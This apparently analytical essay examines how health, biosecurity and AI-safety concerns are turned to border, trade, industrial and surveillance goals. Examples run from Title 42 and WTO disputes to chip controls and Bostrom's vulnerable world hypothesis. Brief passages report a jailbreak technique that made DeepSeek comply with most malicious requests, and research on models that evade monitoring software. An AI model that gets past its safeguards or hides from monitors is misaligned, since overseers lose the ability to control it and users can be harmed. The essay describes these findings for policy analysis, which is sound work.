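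The CDC decided in April 2022 that the Title 42 order was no longer necessary. Several states sued to keep it, and a judge in Louisiana blocked the repeal because the CDC had not asked for public comment first. In November another judge found the policy arbitrary, partly because the CDC had not properly considered milder measures. The states, fearing a surge in migration, then went to the Supreme Court, which kept the order in place while it considered their request. Justice Neil Gorsuch, a conservative, dissented, writing that "the current border crisis is not a COVID crisis". The order ended in May 2023 with the public health emergency.

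Title 42 is one of the clearest cases of absorption. Miller had held his aim for years before the pandemic, the government's own experts objected, and by 2022 supporters were openly defending a health order as a way to control migration. The best defence of the order applies only to its first few weeks, when nobody knew how bad the pandemic would get and governments worldwide were closing borders. It would have been much easier to justify if it had expired after its first 30 days, but officials kept renewing it for three years.

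### The Ebola orders of 2026

The UnPopulist (2025), a newsletter critical of Trump, warned early in his second term that Miller was again looking for a disease to justify closing the Mexican border. Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, which studies health law, cited reports that Trump's advisers had asked allies in the Border Patrol what illnesses migrants had. But when the government next used section 362, the emergency was an Ebola outbreak in central Africa.

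By 12 July 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo had reported 1,873 confirmed Ebola cases and 672 deaths, according to the Federal Register's *Order Under Sections 362 and 365 of the Public Health Service Act* (2026). There was no widely approved vaccine for this strain. In May the CDC had barred foreigners who had been in Congo, Uganda or South Sudan in the previous 21 days, the longest the virus normally takes to cause symptoms. The rule therefore depends on where travellers have been, and they can enter 21 days after leaving those countries. Excluding travellers can also do more against Ebola than it could against Covid, which was already spreading inside the United States.

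The ban covers South Sudan even though it had no confirmed cases in July, and Uganda, which had 20, all linked to Congo. Two members of the public asked the CDC to assess Uganda separately, but it replied that the outbreak crossed borders and could change quickly. Four days after the first order, the government extended the ban to green card holders. Citizens returning from Uganda may still fly home through designated airports and undergo screening, but green card holders on the same route have to wait. Three of the five people who commented on the earlier orders asked for equal treatment, which the CDC said was outside the scope of the order. There is no medical reason to treat the two groups differently, though there may be a legal one, because citizens have a stronger right to return.

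Officials also used a separate order to stop citizens who had been in Congo from boarding flights (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *CDC order under Title 42 imposes entry restrictions on certain noncitizens* (2026)). Since 3 November everyone flying to the United States has had to sign a statement that they have not been in Congo in the past 21 days (CDC, *Requirement for Attestation by All Persons Traveling by Air* (2026)). Applying the restrictions to citizens suggests that officials were mainly thinking about disease, since keeping out Americans does not reduce immigration. On 10 November the CDC renewed the order on foreigners for another 30 days.

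### How trade law tests a health rule

Governments also exclude foreign goods on health grounds, and since 1995 the World Trade Organization (WTO) has had a procedure for checking whether those grounds are genuine. As governments cut tariffs, exporters feared that health rules would replace them. The Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures tries to prevent disguised restrictions, which are trade barriers presented as health or safety measures, while leaving governments free to keep out real pests and diseases. "Sanitary" refers to human and animal health, and "phytosanitary" to plant health.

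A government can challenge another's rule before a panel, which may consult scientists. Each country decides how much risk to accept, and may even aim for zero. The panel examines whether the rule rests on a risk assessment, whether the country that made it treats similar risks alike, and whether a milder rule would give the same protection.

### Salmon and the bait in the water

From 1975 Australia banned imports of uncooked salmon, citing fish diseases that could reach its waters. Canada wanted to sell ocean-caught Pacific salmon there and complained to the WTO in 1995. That year Australian officials drafted a report recommending that the country admit the fish under certain conditions. In the final 1996 version, they recommended keeping the ban.

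The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals from panel rulings, ruled in *Australia – Salmon* (1998) that a risk assessment of this kind has three steps. The government must identify the diseases it fears and the harm they could do. It must then evaluate how likely they are to enter and spread, since showing that they might is not enough, and how each measure it might adopt would change that likelihood. Australia had completed only the first step. Under this test, a government can't defend a ban just by describing a terrible disease, because it must also estimate how much the ban would reduce the risk.

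Australia also broke the rule on consistency. A country breaks this rule if it demands different levels of protection in comparable situations, the difference is arbitrary, and the result is discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. Australia banned Canadian salmon, which people would mostly have cooked and eaten, but admitted live ornamental fish and frozen herring for bait, which anglers put straight into the water. Both imports could carry some of the same diseases as the salmon, and the panel found that they posed at least as great a risk.

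The Appellate Body agreed that the salmon ban was a disguised restriction. Australia had not admitted this, so the Appellate Body considered several warning signs together, including the large unexplained difference in how Australia treated salmon and bait, the lack of a proper risk assessment, and the absence of similarly strict controls on moving salmon within the country. The panel had been struck by the change between the draft and final reports, and suspected that pressure from the domestic salmon industry might explain it.

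The test of a milder alternative is harder for the complaining country to meet, because it has to identify another measure that is reasonably available, achieves the importing country's chosen level of protection and restricts trade significantly less. The Appellate Body decided that the panel had applied this test to the wrong measure, but it lacked the facts to apply the test to the right one. Australia then admitted salmon only in pieces that were nearly ready for retail sale. In 2000 a second panel ruled that this was still more restrictive than necessary.

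### Apples and the meaning of "negligible"

Australia banned New Zealand apples in 1921 for fear of fire blight, a bacterial disease of apple and pear trees. In 2006 it agreed to admit them under conditions that included orchard inspections and disinfection. New Zealand thought these conditions were far stricter than the risk justified and complained the next year.

Much of *Australia – Apples* (2010) concerned how Australia had turned words into numbers. Its analysts estimated the chance of each step by which a pest might travel from a New Zealand orchard to an Australian tree. They rated some steps "negligible", meaning that the event would almost certainly not occur, and gave them a probability between zero and one in a million. Their model treated every value in that range as equally likely, so the average was one in two million. For a single apple that is tiny, but if Australia imported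 200 million apples a year, a step with that probability would happen

200,000,000 × 0.0000005 = 100 times a year.

The analysts had therefore described an event as almost certain not to happen but modelled it as something that could happen about twice a week. The panel found that this method exaggerated the risk and that the assessment lacked adequate scientific support. The Appellate Body upheld the panel's conclusion that the assessment was inadequate. Anyone who multiplies a small guessed probability by a very large number, such as a number of apples or future lives, can make the same mistake.

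New Zealand did less well on the other tests. It argued that Australia was more lenient towards Japanese pears, but did not convince the panel that the situations were comparable, so the panel found no disguised restriction. New Zealand also proposed that Australia require only that apples be mature and show no symptoms of fire blight. The panel accepted this alternative, but the Appellate Body reversed that finding because the panel had relied too much on the flaws in Australia's risk assessment, which did not prove that the risk was low. Australia still had to change its rules, and the first New Zealand apples in ninety years arrived in 2011.

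### What the test cannot catch

A government can do its science properly and still want to protect its farmers from foreign competition. If its rule passes every test, the WTO will allow it, and probably should, because the rule would make sense even without that motive. A government can also set a very strict level of protection against pests and disease and apply it consistently, which may keep out most foreign goods without breaking the agreement. When the evidence is insufficient, it can adopt a provisional measure as long as it keeps looking for better evidence and reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

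The WTO dispute procedure is slow, and only governments can use it. Canadian exporters waited three years for the salmon ruling and got no compensation for the sales they had lost. Since December 2019, the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals because the United States has blocked new appointments, so a losing government can stall a case by appealing.

The agreement covers only trade, so Mexico could not have used it to challenge Title 42. The International Health Regulations, a treaty on the international spread of disease, contain similar rules for travellers. A country's extra health measures must rest on scientific principles and be no more intrusive than reasonable alternatives. It would have been hard to justify Title 42 under that standard by 2022. But the treaty has no equivalent of WTO panels, which one country can force another to face.

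### The BIOSECURE Act

The BIOSECURE Act seems to concern biosecurity in its second sense. Baker McKenzie's *The BIOSECURE Act becomes law* (2026) describes it as restricting federal contracts and grants that involve "biotechnology companies of concern". The first version, which members of Congress introduced in January 2024, named four firms: BGI, MGI and Complete Genomics, which work in gene sequencing, and WuXi AppTec, which develops and makes drugs for other companies. A later version added WuXi Biologics.

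Supporters feared that BGI and similar firms would pass Americans' genetic data to the Chinese state, which can legally require companies to help its intelligence services. *Reuters* had reported in 2021 that BGI developed a popular prenatal test with the Chinese military. Supporters also feared that American drug makers depended so heavily on Chinese contractors that Beijing could threaten the supply of medicines in a crisis. The companies denied that they were a danger to the United States.

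Companies had financial interests on both sides, as in Yandle's account of bootleggers and Baptists. American makers of sequencing machines and non-Chinese drug manufacturers stood to gain customers. Many small American biotechnology firms stood to lose because they used cheap, fast Chinese contractors. In a 2024 survey by BIO, the industry's trade association, 79 per cent of the firms that answered had at least one contract with a Chinese-owned or China-based manufacturer, and they thought replacing these partners could take up to eight years. BIO had at first defended WuXi AppTec but changed sides under pressure from Congress.

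The bill failed in 2024, partly because of concerns about due process for the named companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). It came back in the annual defence bill, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025. The final text names no companies. Sidley's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) explains that a firm can fall under the ban if the Pentagon lists it as a Chinese military company or if officials designate it under a set of criteria. The Pentagon's list of January 2025 included BGI and MGI but not WuXi AppTec. Mondaq's *BIOSECURE Included in Draft National Defense Authorization Act of 2026* notes that the new version also added procedural protections that could lead officials to withdraw a designation. These changes made the law fairer, since officials must now give reasons that a company can answer.

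The Act is law, but its ban is not yet in force. Under the timetable in Tiber Creek Group's *Fiscal Year 2026 NDAA* (2025), the White House budget office has until 18 December 2026 to publish its first list of companies. It then has 180 days to issue guidance, and procurement officials have another year to rewrite the contracting rules. The ban takes effect for companies on the Pentagon's list 60 days after that, so it could start as late as August 2028. In *BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law* (2025), the law firm Akin expects the effects to come sooner, because commercial partners will leave a company once it is listed.

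Almost none of this concerns pathogens. Officials can designate a firm controlled by a foreign adversary if it has ties to that country's military or intelligence services, passes genetic data to its government, or collects such data without consent. Military research could conceivably include biological weapons, but officials don't need evidence of that to designate a firm. The argument about supply is much stronger than the one about data for WuXi AppTec, which mainly makes drugs for others, while the argument about data is much stronger for a company that sells sequencing machines. The Justice Department has also restricted bulk transfers of Americans' genetic data to China since April 2025, which addresses the concern about data more directly. Supporters can answer that transfers are hard to detect, so it is safer not to use the equipment.

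The same companies have since faced restrictions for other reasons. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security banned imports from three BGI group firms over links to forced labour in Xinjiang (Select Committee on the CCP, *DHS Bans Imports From Three Chinese Genomic Companies*, 2026). That month the Treasury proposed limits on American investment in Chinese biotechnology, which would join chips and AI on a list of sensitive technologies. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the proposal as a step towards medicines "researched, developed, and made in America" (Select Committee on the CCP, *New Biotech Investment Rules Help Stop CCP Takeover of Medicine Supply Chains*, 2026). The proposal would not restrict the licensing deals through which large drug companies buy rights to Chinese medicines (Liu, *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed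 COINS Act restrictions*, 2026).

Moolenaar openly wanted production to move to America, and the Act's sponsors openly cited concerns about armies, data and supply chains. Apart from its name, the BIOSECURE Act therefore draws little on warnings about dangerous germs, which makes it a much weaker case of absorption than Title 42. The Act does not require companies that make DNA to order to check whether a customer has asked for part of a deadly virus, as a law against the misuse of pathogens might. Such a requirement would have to cover American companies as well as Chinese ones.

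## How a danger to humanity becomes a contest between nations

Congress aimed the BIOSECURE Act more at a rival country than at a hazard. Focusing on a rival can do more damage when the hazard threatens every country, because governments may then compete to build what they had reason to restrain.

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, studied this problem in his doctoral dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023). Securitization theorists use "macrosecuritization" to mean presenting an issue as a threat to something larger than a state, such as a civilisation or all of humanity. In his abstract, reprinted on the memorial page *Nathan A Sears 1987 2023*, Sears argued that the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree, because no world authority can act for humanity. Their leaders hear two competing accounts of the danger. In one, a technology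 threatens everyone, and governments should restrain themselves together. In the other, a foreign power threatens the nation, and the government should grow stronger, often by getting the technology first. Sears thought collective efforts fail when leaders come to fear the rival more than the technology.

He argued that which account wins depends on how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups have influence and what they want, and what leaders believe about the threat. Writing about a danger may change what leaders believe, but it can hardly change the balance of power.

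Haydn Belfield, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, summarises Sears's cases in the tribute *Nathan Sears* (2023). The great powers agreed to treat nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter as threats to everyone, but did not agree on the control of atomic energy, climate change, the abolition of nuclear weapons, biodiversity loss or AI. Belfield doubts that biological weapons belong among the successes, because the Soviet Union joined the treaty against them and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The Soviet programme is also awkward for the theory, because one of the most powerful governments cheated even after governments had accepted that the danger threatened everyone.

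### The plan to share control of the atom

The attempt to put atomic energy under international control, one of Sears's three detailed case studies, seems to fit his argument well. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to open talks with the Soviet Union before an arms race began. By March 1946 a group of experts including Robert Oppenheimer had drafted the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a detailed plan for the State Department. Under the plan, a United Nations authority would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages.

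President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan at the UN, largely because Congress trusted him. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how Baruch changed it. He demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and wanted the Soviet Union to have no veto over the punishment. He also gave mining and refining back to private companies. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States kept its bombs. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets had only two secrets to bargain with, their research and their uranium, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue.

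The Soviet Union proposed instead that the United States destroy its bombs within three months and that each country punish its own offenders. By the middle of 1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. The talks ended that December, when ten countries voted for Baruch's plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

The scientists were the originators here and Baruch was an adopter. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that he may have wanted to protect the United States if the plan failed, to keep private business in the nuclear industry, and to be more than a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. Returning the mines to private owners did nothing to prevent atomic war, so that part of his plan looks like a small case of absorption.

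But the plan would probably have failed even without Baruch. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined". After August 1945 Stalin was committed to building his own bomb and would not accept foreign inspectors. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown American bombers where the Soviet plants were. The United States, meanwhile, was bringing its soldiers home and counted on the bomb to defend Europe. More careful language would not have removed any of these obstacles. The national framing won and the plan failed, but the rivalry between the two countries may well have caused both.

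Later scholars have offered other explanations. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov argue that a warning that humanity's time may run out conflicts with a system of sovereign states built on the assumption that it will last indefinitely. Governments therefore learn to regard nuclear weapons as something humanity can live with. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), which builds on Sears, emphasises timing more. Its summary, *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, explains that Truman was only half persuaded of the danger to humanity and that Stalin seems never to have considered international control. By the time most people recognised the danger, countries had organised their defences around the bomb, which made it hard to give up. If that is right, a warning to all humanity has its best chance early,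 before armies depend on the technology, even though the evidence is weakest then.

### From superintelligence to a national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner used to work on the OpenAI team that studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. In June 2024, shortly after OpenAI dismissed him, he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay. He predicted that AI would be able to do the work of an AI researcher by about 2027 and would then speed up its own improvement until it reached superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He devoted a chapter to warning that nobody yet knew how to reliably control such a system.

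Aschenbrenner then argued that this danger called for a government project. Researchers would need time to solve the control problem just when AI was improving fastest. A country could spend an extra six months on safety and stay ahead if its lead was one or two years, but not if it was one or two months. China could wipe out an American lead by stealing a trained model. AI companies therefore had to guard their work as closely as weapons secrets, which he thought they could do only with the government's help. He expected the government to take charge by 2027 or 2028, in what he called "the Project".

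This argument turns a danger from AI into a reason to build it first. Aschenbrenner wrote that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win". By one critic's count, the essay contains "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Of its seven uses of "existential", three describe a race with China, and only one clearly refers to AI's danger to humanity. Aschenbrenner was both originator and adopter, and nothing suggests that his concern about control was a pretence.

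Some of his critics, drawing on Sears, accuse him of choosing the kind of framing with the worst record. They also find gaps in his argument. He dismissed a pause in a few words, and his reasoning was partly circular. He rejected a pause because of national security, yet part of his case for treating AI as a national security matter was that a pause was impossible. He also believed that superintelligence could defeat even a nuclear deterrent, which would give a rival a strong reason to attack before the Project succeeded. And his plan requires security officials to slow down once they are ahead, but the Manhattan Project kept going after its leaders learned that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

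Aschenbrenner's defenders can reply that the rivalry he described already existed. In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The American commission on AI and national security wrote its hawkish report in 2021, and the US government restricted chip sales the following year. Sears's theory partly supports this reply, because he gave the balance of power a large role. The joint halt that critics prefer would also need China's consent and some form of inspection, and the atomic negotiations failed over both consent and inspection.

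This rebuts the charge that Aschenbrenner invented the contest. It doesn't excuse him for barely examining the alternatives, because he was recommending a policy as well as making a forecast. His influence is hard to measure. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AI that matches people at most tasks. The proposal resembled his, but the commission exists to study Chinese power and had its own reasons for making it. As of December 2026, the leading American models still come from private companies.

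### Chip controls and their three justifications

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. The Commerce Department justified the restrictions by saying that China used advanced computing to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to monitor its own citizens. The restrictions address the military danger fairly well, because an army with fewer chips can run fewer simulations. But many military programs need only a few chips, which a government can take from civilian users or buy from smugglers.

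American companies have commercial interests both for and against the controls. The controls hold back the Chinese competitors of OpenAI and Anthropic, but the chip designer Nvidia loses a large market to Huawei. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. The payment does not reduce the chip's military usefulness. The administration's better argument was that Chinese developers who depend on American chips will be slower to build an industry of their own. But that is a reason to sell the chips, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they are too dangerous to export.

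Some safety researchers support the controls for a third reason. Dario Amodei, who wrote about AI accidents before he co-founded Anthropic, argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies extra time to build AI more carefully. He also fears what an autocracy would do with powerful AI, and his company competes with Chinese developers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes a different case. They want governments to treat AI chips somewhat like bomb-grade uranium, to keep them from terrorists and rogue states. They also oppose an American Manhattan Project for AI, because they expect China would threaten or sabotage it. A person can therefore support chip controls without supporting the race that Aschenbrenner described.

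Amodei's argument works only if American companies use the extra time for safety. Fewer chips in China may reduce the chance that a Chinese company loses control of a system, but they don't directly reduce the same danger at American companies. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, doubts that the lead will last long enough to be useful. He reports that the gap in performance between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. But those figures come from users' ratings of chatbots, and two companies' chatbots can earn similar ratings even if one company has far more computing power for its next model.

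Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy a restricted Nvidia chip could still rent time on one in another country (TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*). A Commerce Department rule closing this route took effect on 19 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The rule fits both the military and the safety arguments, since a rented chip can train the same model as a purchased one. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that the administration was divided over how to regulate these sales and that officials were preparing for a Chinese response. The argument has continued in Congress, where Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December (ABC News'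 *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026)).

On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own restrictions on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that the draft covers installing restricted models abroad but lets foreigners use them through websites and apps. It also exempts technology that developers have already published. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. The exemptions fit that aim poorly, because a criminal can misuse a model through a website or download an open one. They make more sense if Beijing mainly wants to keep valuable knowledge at home while its companies keep winning foreign users, though no government could recall a model that people have already downloaded. *MOFCOM's New Rules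 and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026) reports that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until the final rules take effect.

### What OpenAI asked for in March 2025

Companies also use the rivalry to argue against rules at home. Their argument reflects what Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should drop safety rules to win and then deal with the consequences from a position of strength. In February 2025 the White House invited proposals for a national AI plan. OpenAI, in a response Abiri quotes, warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google told the same officials that "policy decisions will determine the outcome" of a global competition.

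OpenAI made its submission two months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that anyone could download for free. OpenAI called DeepSeek state-subsidised and state-controlled. It proposed that America's closest partners prohibit Chinese equipment, as well as Chinese models that violate users' privacy or create security risks such as the theft of intellectual property. When journalists described this as a call for a ban, OpenAI replied that it did not want to stop people from using DeepSeek, but wanted more countries to be able to buy American chips, provided their data centres avoided risky Chinese technology.

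DeepSeek's own app poses a real privacy danger because it sends users' messages to servers in China, where the state can demand them. That danger mostly disappears when a hospital in Ohio downloads the model and runs it on its own computers, though hidden flaws could still matter there. OpenAI warned that Beijing might force DeepSeek to manipulate its models, and a power company would be right to worry about that. A rule for power companies could require tests of every model, wherever it came from. A rule based on nationality is simpler to enforce and might keep out a flawed model that passed the tests, but it also removes a free-of-charge competitor from OpenAI's market. OpenAI had also accused DeepSeek of stealing intellectual property by training on OpenAI's outputs, which may be a fair grievance but is a commercial one.

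The copyright proposal has less to do with any danger. OpenAI asked the government to protect its freedom to train models on copyrighted works without permission, under the American doctrine of fair use. It argued that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could use all available data and American ones could not. Access to data does affect competition, since a model trained on less text will usually be worse. But American companies could also get the text by paying for it, as OpenAI already did with several publishers, so the proposal was largely about who bears the cost.

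OpenAI had also wanted to be free to train on copyrighted material before it gave China as the reason. In written evidence to a House of Lords committee in late 2023, it said that it could not train leading models without such material, because books and articles in the public domain would not produce systems that met people's needs. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for infringement that December. OpenAI's legal argument may still be right. In June 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled, on ordinary copyright grounds, that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use. The White House published its plan that July without mentioning copyright. It did not ban Chinese models either, but told a government centre to test them.

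### Two safety institutes lose the word "safety"

That centre had begun as the US AI Safety Institute. Britain and the United States announced their institutes in November 2023 to test frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. On 14 February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the British institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI, including fraud and child abuse images.

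The institute's name changed more than its research did. It had worked on weapons and cyberattacks from the start, and in July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. In December 2026 it published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which concerns models that solve hard problems without visible reasoning and evade monitoring software. This danger worried Aschenbrenner, and it isn't specific to any country. People who care about biased hiring software have a better reason to complain, because ministers removed that subject from the institute's list.

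The American change went further. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that the institute's new agreement with outside researchers no longer mentioned AI safety or fairness and asked them to help reduce "ideological bias". In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", an accusation of absorption, but he gave the centre a mandate focused largely on national security. It would still test whether American models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, but it would also examine foreign models for hidden flaws and oppose foreign rules that burden American companies.

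In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. Testers using a common trick for getting around safeguards got DeepSeek's most secure model to comply with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. Anyone thinking of using DeepSeek would want to know that, and the old institute could have run the same test. The centre also counted how often the models repeated the Chinese government's positions. That helps readers who want reliable answers about Taiwan, but it has little to do with whether people can control an AI system.

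### Did race talk lower the standards for military AI?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) make the broader accusation that AI companies and safety organisations have used talk of a race with China and of human extinction to push AI into military systems that don't meet established safety standards. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies.

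Khlaaf and West compare AI safety with the standards of nuclear engineering. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped found the formal study of technological risk during the Cold War. He recommended that nuclear power expose nobody to more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, and that designers aim for far less. An engineer can calculate the risk from a reactor and compare it with that limit. Starr also thought that in a democracy, engineers should estimate the risk and the public's representatives should decide how much to accept. Khlaaf and West point out that governments have agreed on no such limits for AI, so the companies that build the models also decide how much risk is acceptable. They add that AI developers have borrowed engineers' terms and changed their meaning. In engineering, a "safety case" is a documented argument that a system is safe enough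 for a stated use. A general-purpose model has no single stated use, so an AI developer's "safety case" can offer much less assurance.

The comparison with Starr is persuasive because he worked during a real arms race and still insisted on limits, which shows that competing with a rival doesn't have to mean lowering standards. But Khlaaf and West rely mainly on history, definitions and public statements, which can't establish that standards fell or why. Establishing that would require an example of a weapon or planning system that the armed forces accepted at a level of risk they had previously refused, and records of what persuaded them. Limits for AI also can't have been lowered if nobody ever set them. A more precise complaint is that officials may exempt AI from the limits that already apply to other military equipment.

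Later events support the part of the accusation about the race. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons, and two of its executives explained the change by citing global competition and the need for democracies to lead. In a January 2026 strategy memo, the Pentagon told officials to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. Khlaaf and West had warned about almost exactly this trade-off.

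The evidence about extinction is much thinner. People who fear that AI could kill everyone have usually asked governments to slow down, and some of them have campaigned for years against autonomous weapons. In early 2026 Anthropic, whose leaders talk about both extinction and the race with China, refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons, saying the models were not reliable enough. Fear of extinction becomes an argument for moving faster only when someone adds, as Aschenbrenner did, that the safest outcome is for their own country to develop such AI first.

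## How AI safety arguments support monitoring

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued that people may one day invent something so destructive and so easy to use that only constant monitoring of everyone could prevent a catastrophe. Bostrom himself connected his warning to surveillance, whereas the scientists who warned about Covid did not ask the government to expel migrants. A politician who cites the paper in support of surveillance may therefore be describing it correctly, provided the politician also states Bostrom's conditions.

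### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck, and it can't uninvent a technology. His main example of a black ball is an imaginary atomic bomb that is easy to make. A real one requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass had been enough, no government could have kept the method secret for long or removed all the glass and metal from the world.

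Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People's motives vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

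Surveillance matters mainly for black balls that individuals or small groups could use. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. In a world of 8 billion people, that is more than 8,000, and civilisation would not survive if each of them destroyed a city. Threats of punishment would not stop them. Bostrom estimates that even halving their number through persuasion would cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

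He reasons that nobody knows how destructive the technology would be, even to within several factors of ten. Suppose it would take between 10 and 100,000 willing users to devastate civilisation, and the number is equally likely to fall within each of the four factors of ten in that range. Halving the number of willing users prevents disaster only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one. That gap is a factor of two, or about 0.3 of a factor of ten, so the chance that halving prevents disaster is about 0.3 ÷ 4, or 7.5 per cent.

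Bostrom therefore imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes suspicious ones to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. The system would be much less useful against other black balls. Governments can punish polluters after the fact, and tighter control at home might even make wars between states worse.

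If a scientist published a discovery that could destroy civilization, officials might have only days or hours to respond, which is too little time to build a system of mass surveillance. Bostrom considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, but he admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", which a later government would only have to switch on.

### Bostrom's caveats and his critics

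Bostrom doesn't claim the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He deliberately leaves out most of the arguments against surveillance and gives no overall verdict. He told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". As first steps, he suggests background checks in some biology laboratories and closer tracking of key materials. A commenter on the essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* complains that critics often misread Bostrom, and says his claim covers only a weapon that could start a pandemic and kill billions. But Bostrom wrote that being able to handle such inventions in general would require real-time worldwide surveillance.

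Bostrom argues that the case for mass surveillance is strong roughly in proportion to how probable the vulnerable world hypothesis is. This ignores how much surveillance would reduce the risk and how much liberty it would take away. He adds that the system would probably save money even if no civilization-destroying technology existed, because the police could use it against ordinary crime. A government that only wanted to reduce burglary could cite that passage without mentioning catastrophe.

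The essay *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* objects that few people want a global catastrophe. This is a weak reply if the bomb is easy to make, because a few people would be enough. The objection is stronger when a weapon takes skill, money and a team, because very few people who want a catastrophe have all three. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, worries that surveillance would create the people it was supposed to stop. He names the effect after a character in a Liu Cixin novel who invites aliens to invade after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel can't establish how common such people are, but Bostrom's calculation does treat their number as largely independent of how governments behave. Ćirković would rather map dangerous technologies in advance, though a good map would also help anyone looking for them.

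In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask who would speak for humanity in such a system, and fear that it would serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2023) takes the hypothesis seriously but calls the remedy extreme. He also worries that technical solutions transfer power to the people who build them. He suggests research into "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic plans while giving strong guarantees of freedom and privacy, but he doesn't yet have a design.

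An AI model that could guide a beginner through making a deadly virus would be close to Bostrom's easy bomb. Governments and companies have so far responded with much narrower monitoring than the Panopticon. It is aimed at the chips that run AI, the customers who rent those chips and the people who use the models.

### Where the chips are

By one estimate, smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, in breach of American export controls. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an article for a Georgetown University research centre, compares their combined computing power to that of one or two leading AI supercomputers. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require the Commerce Department to mandate some mechanism for checking whether exported chips had been diverted.

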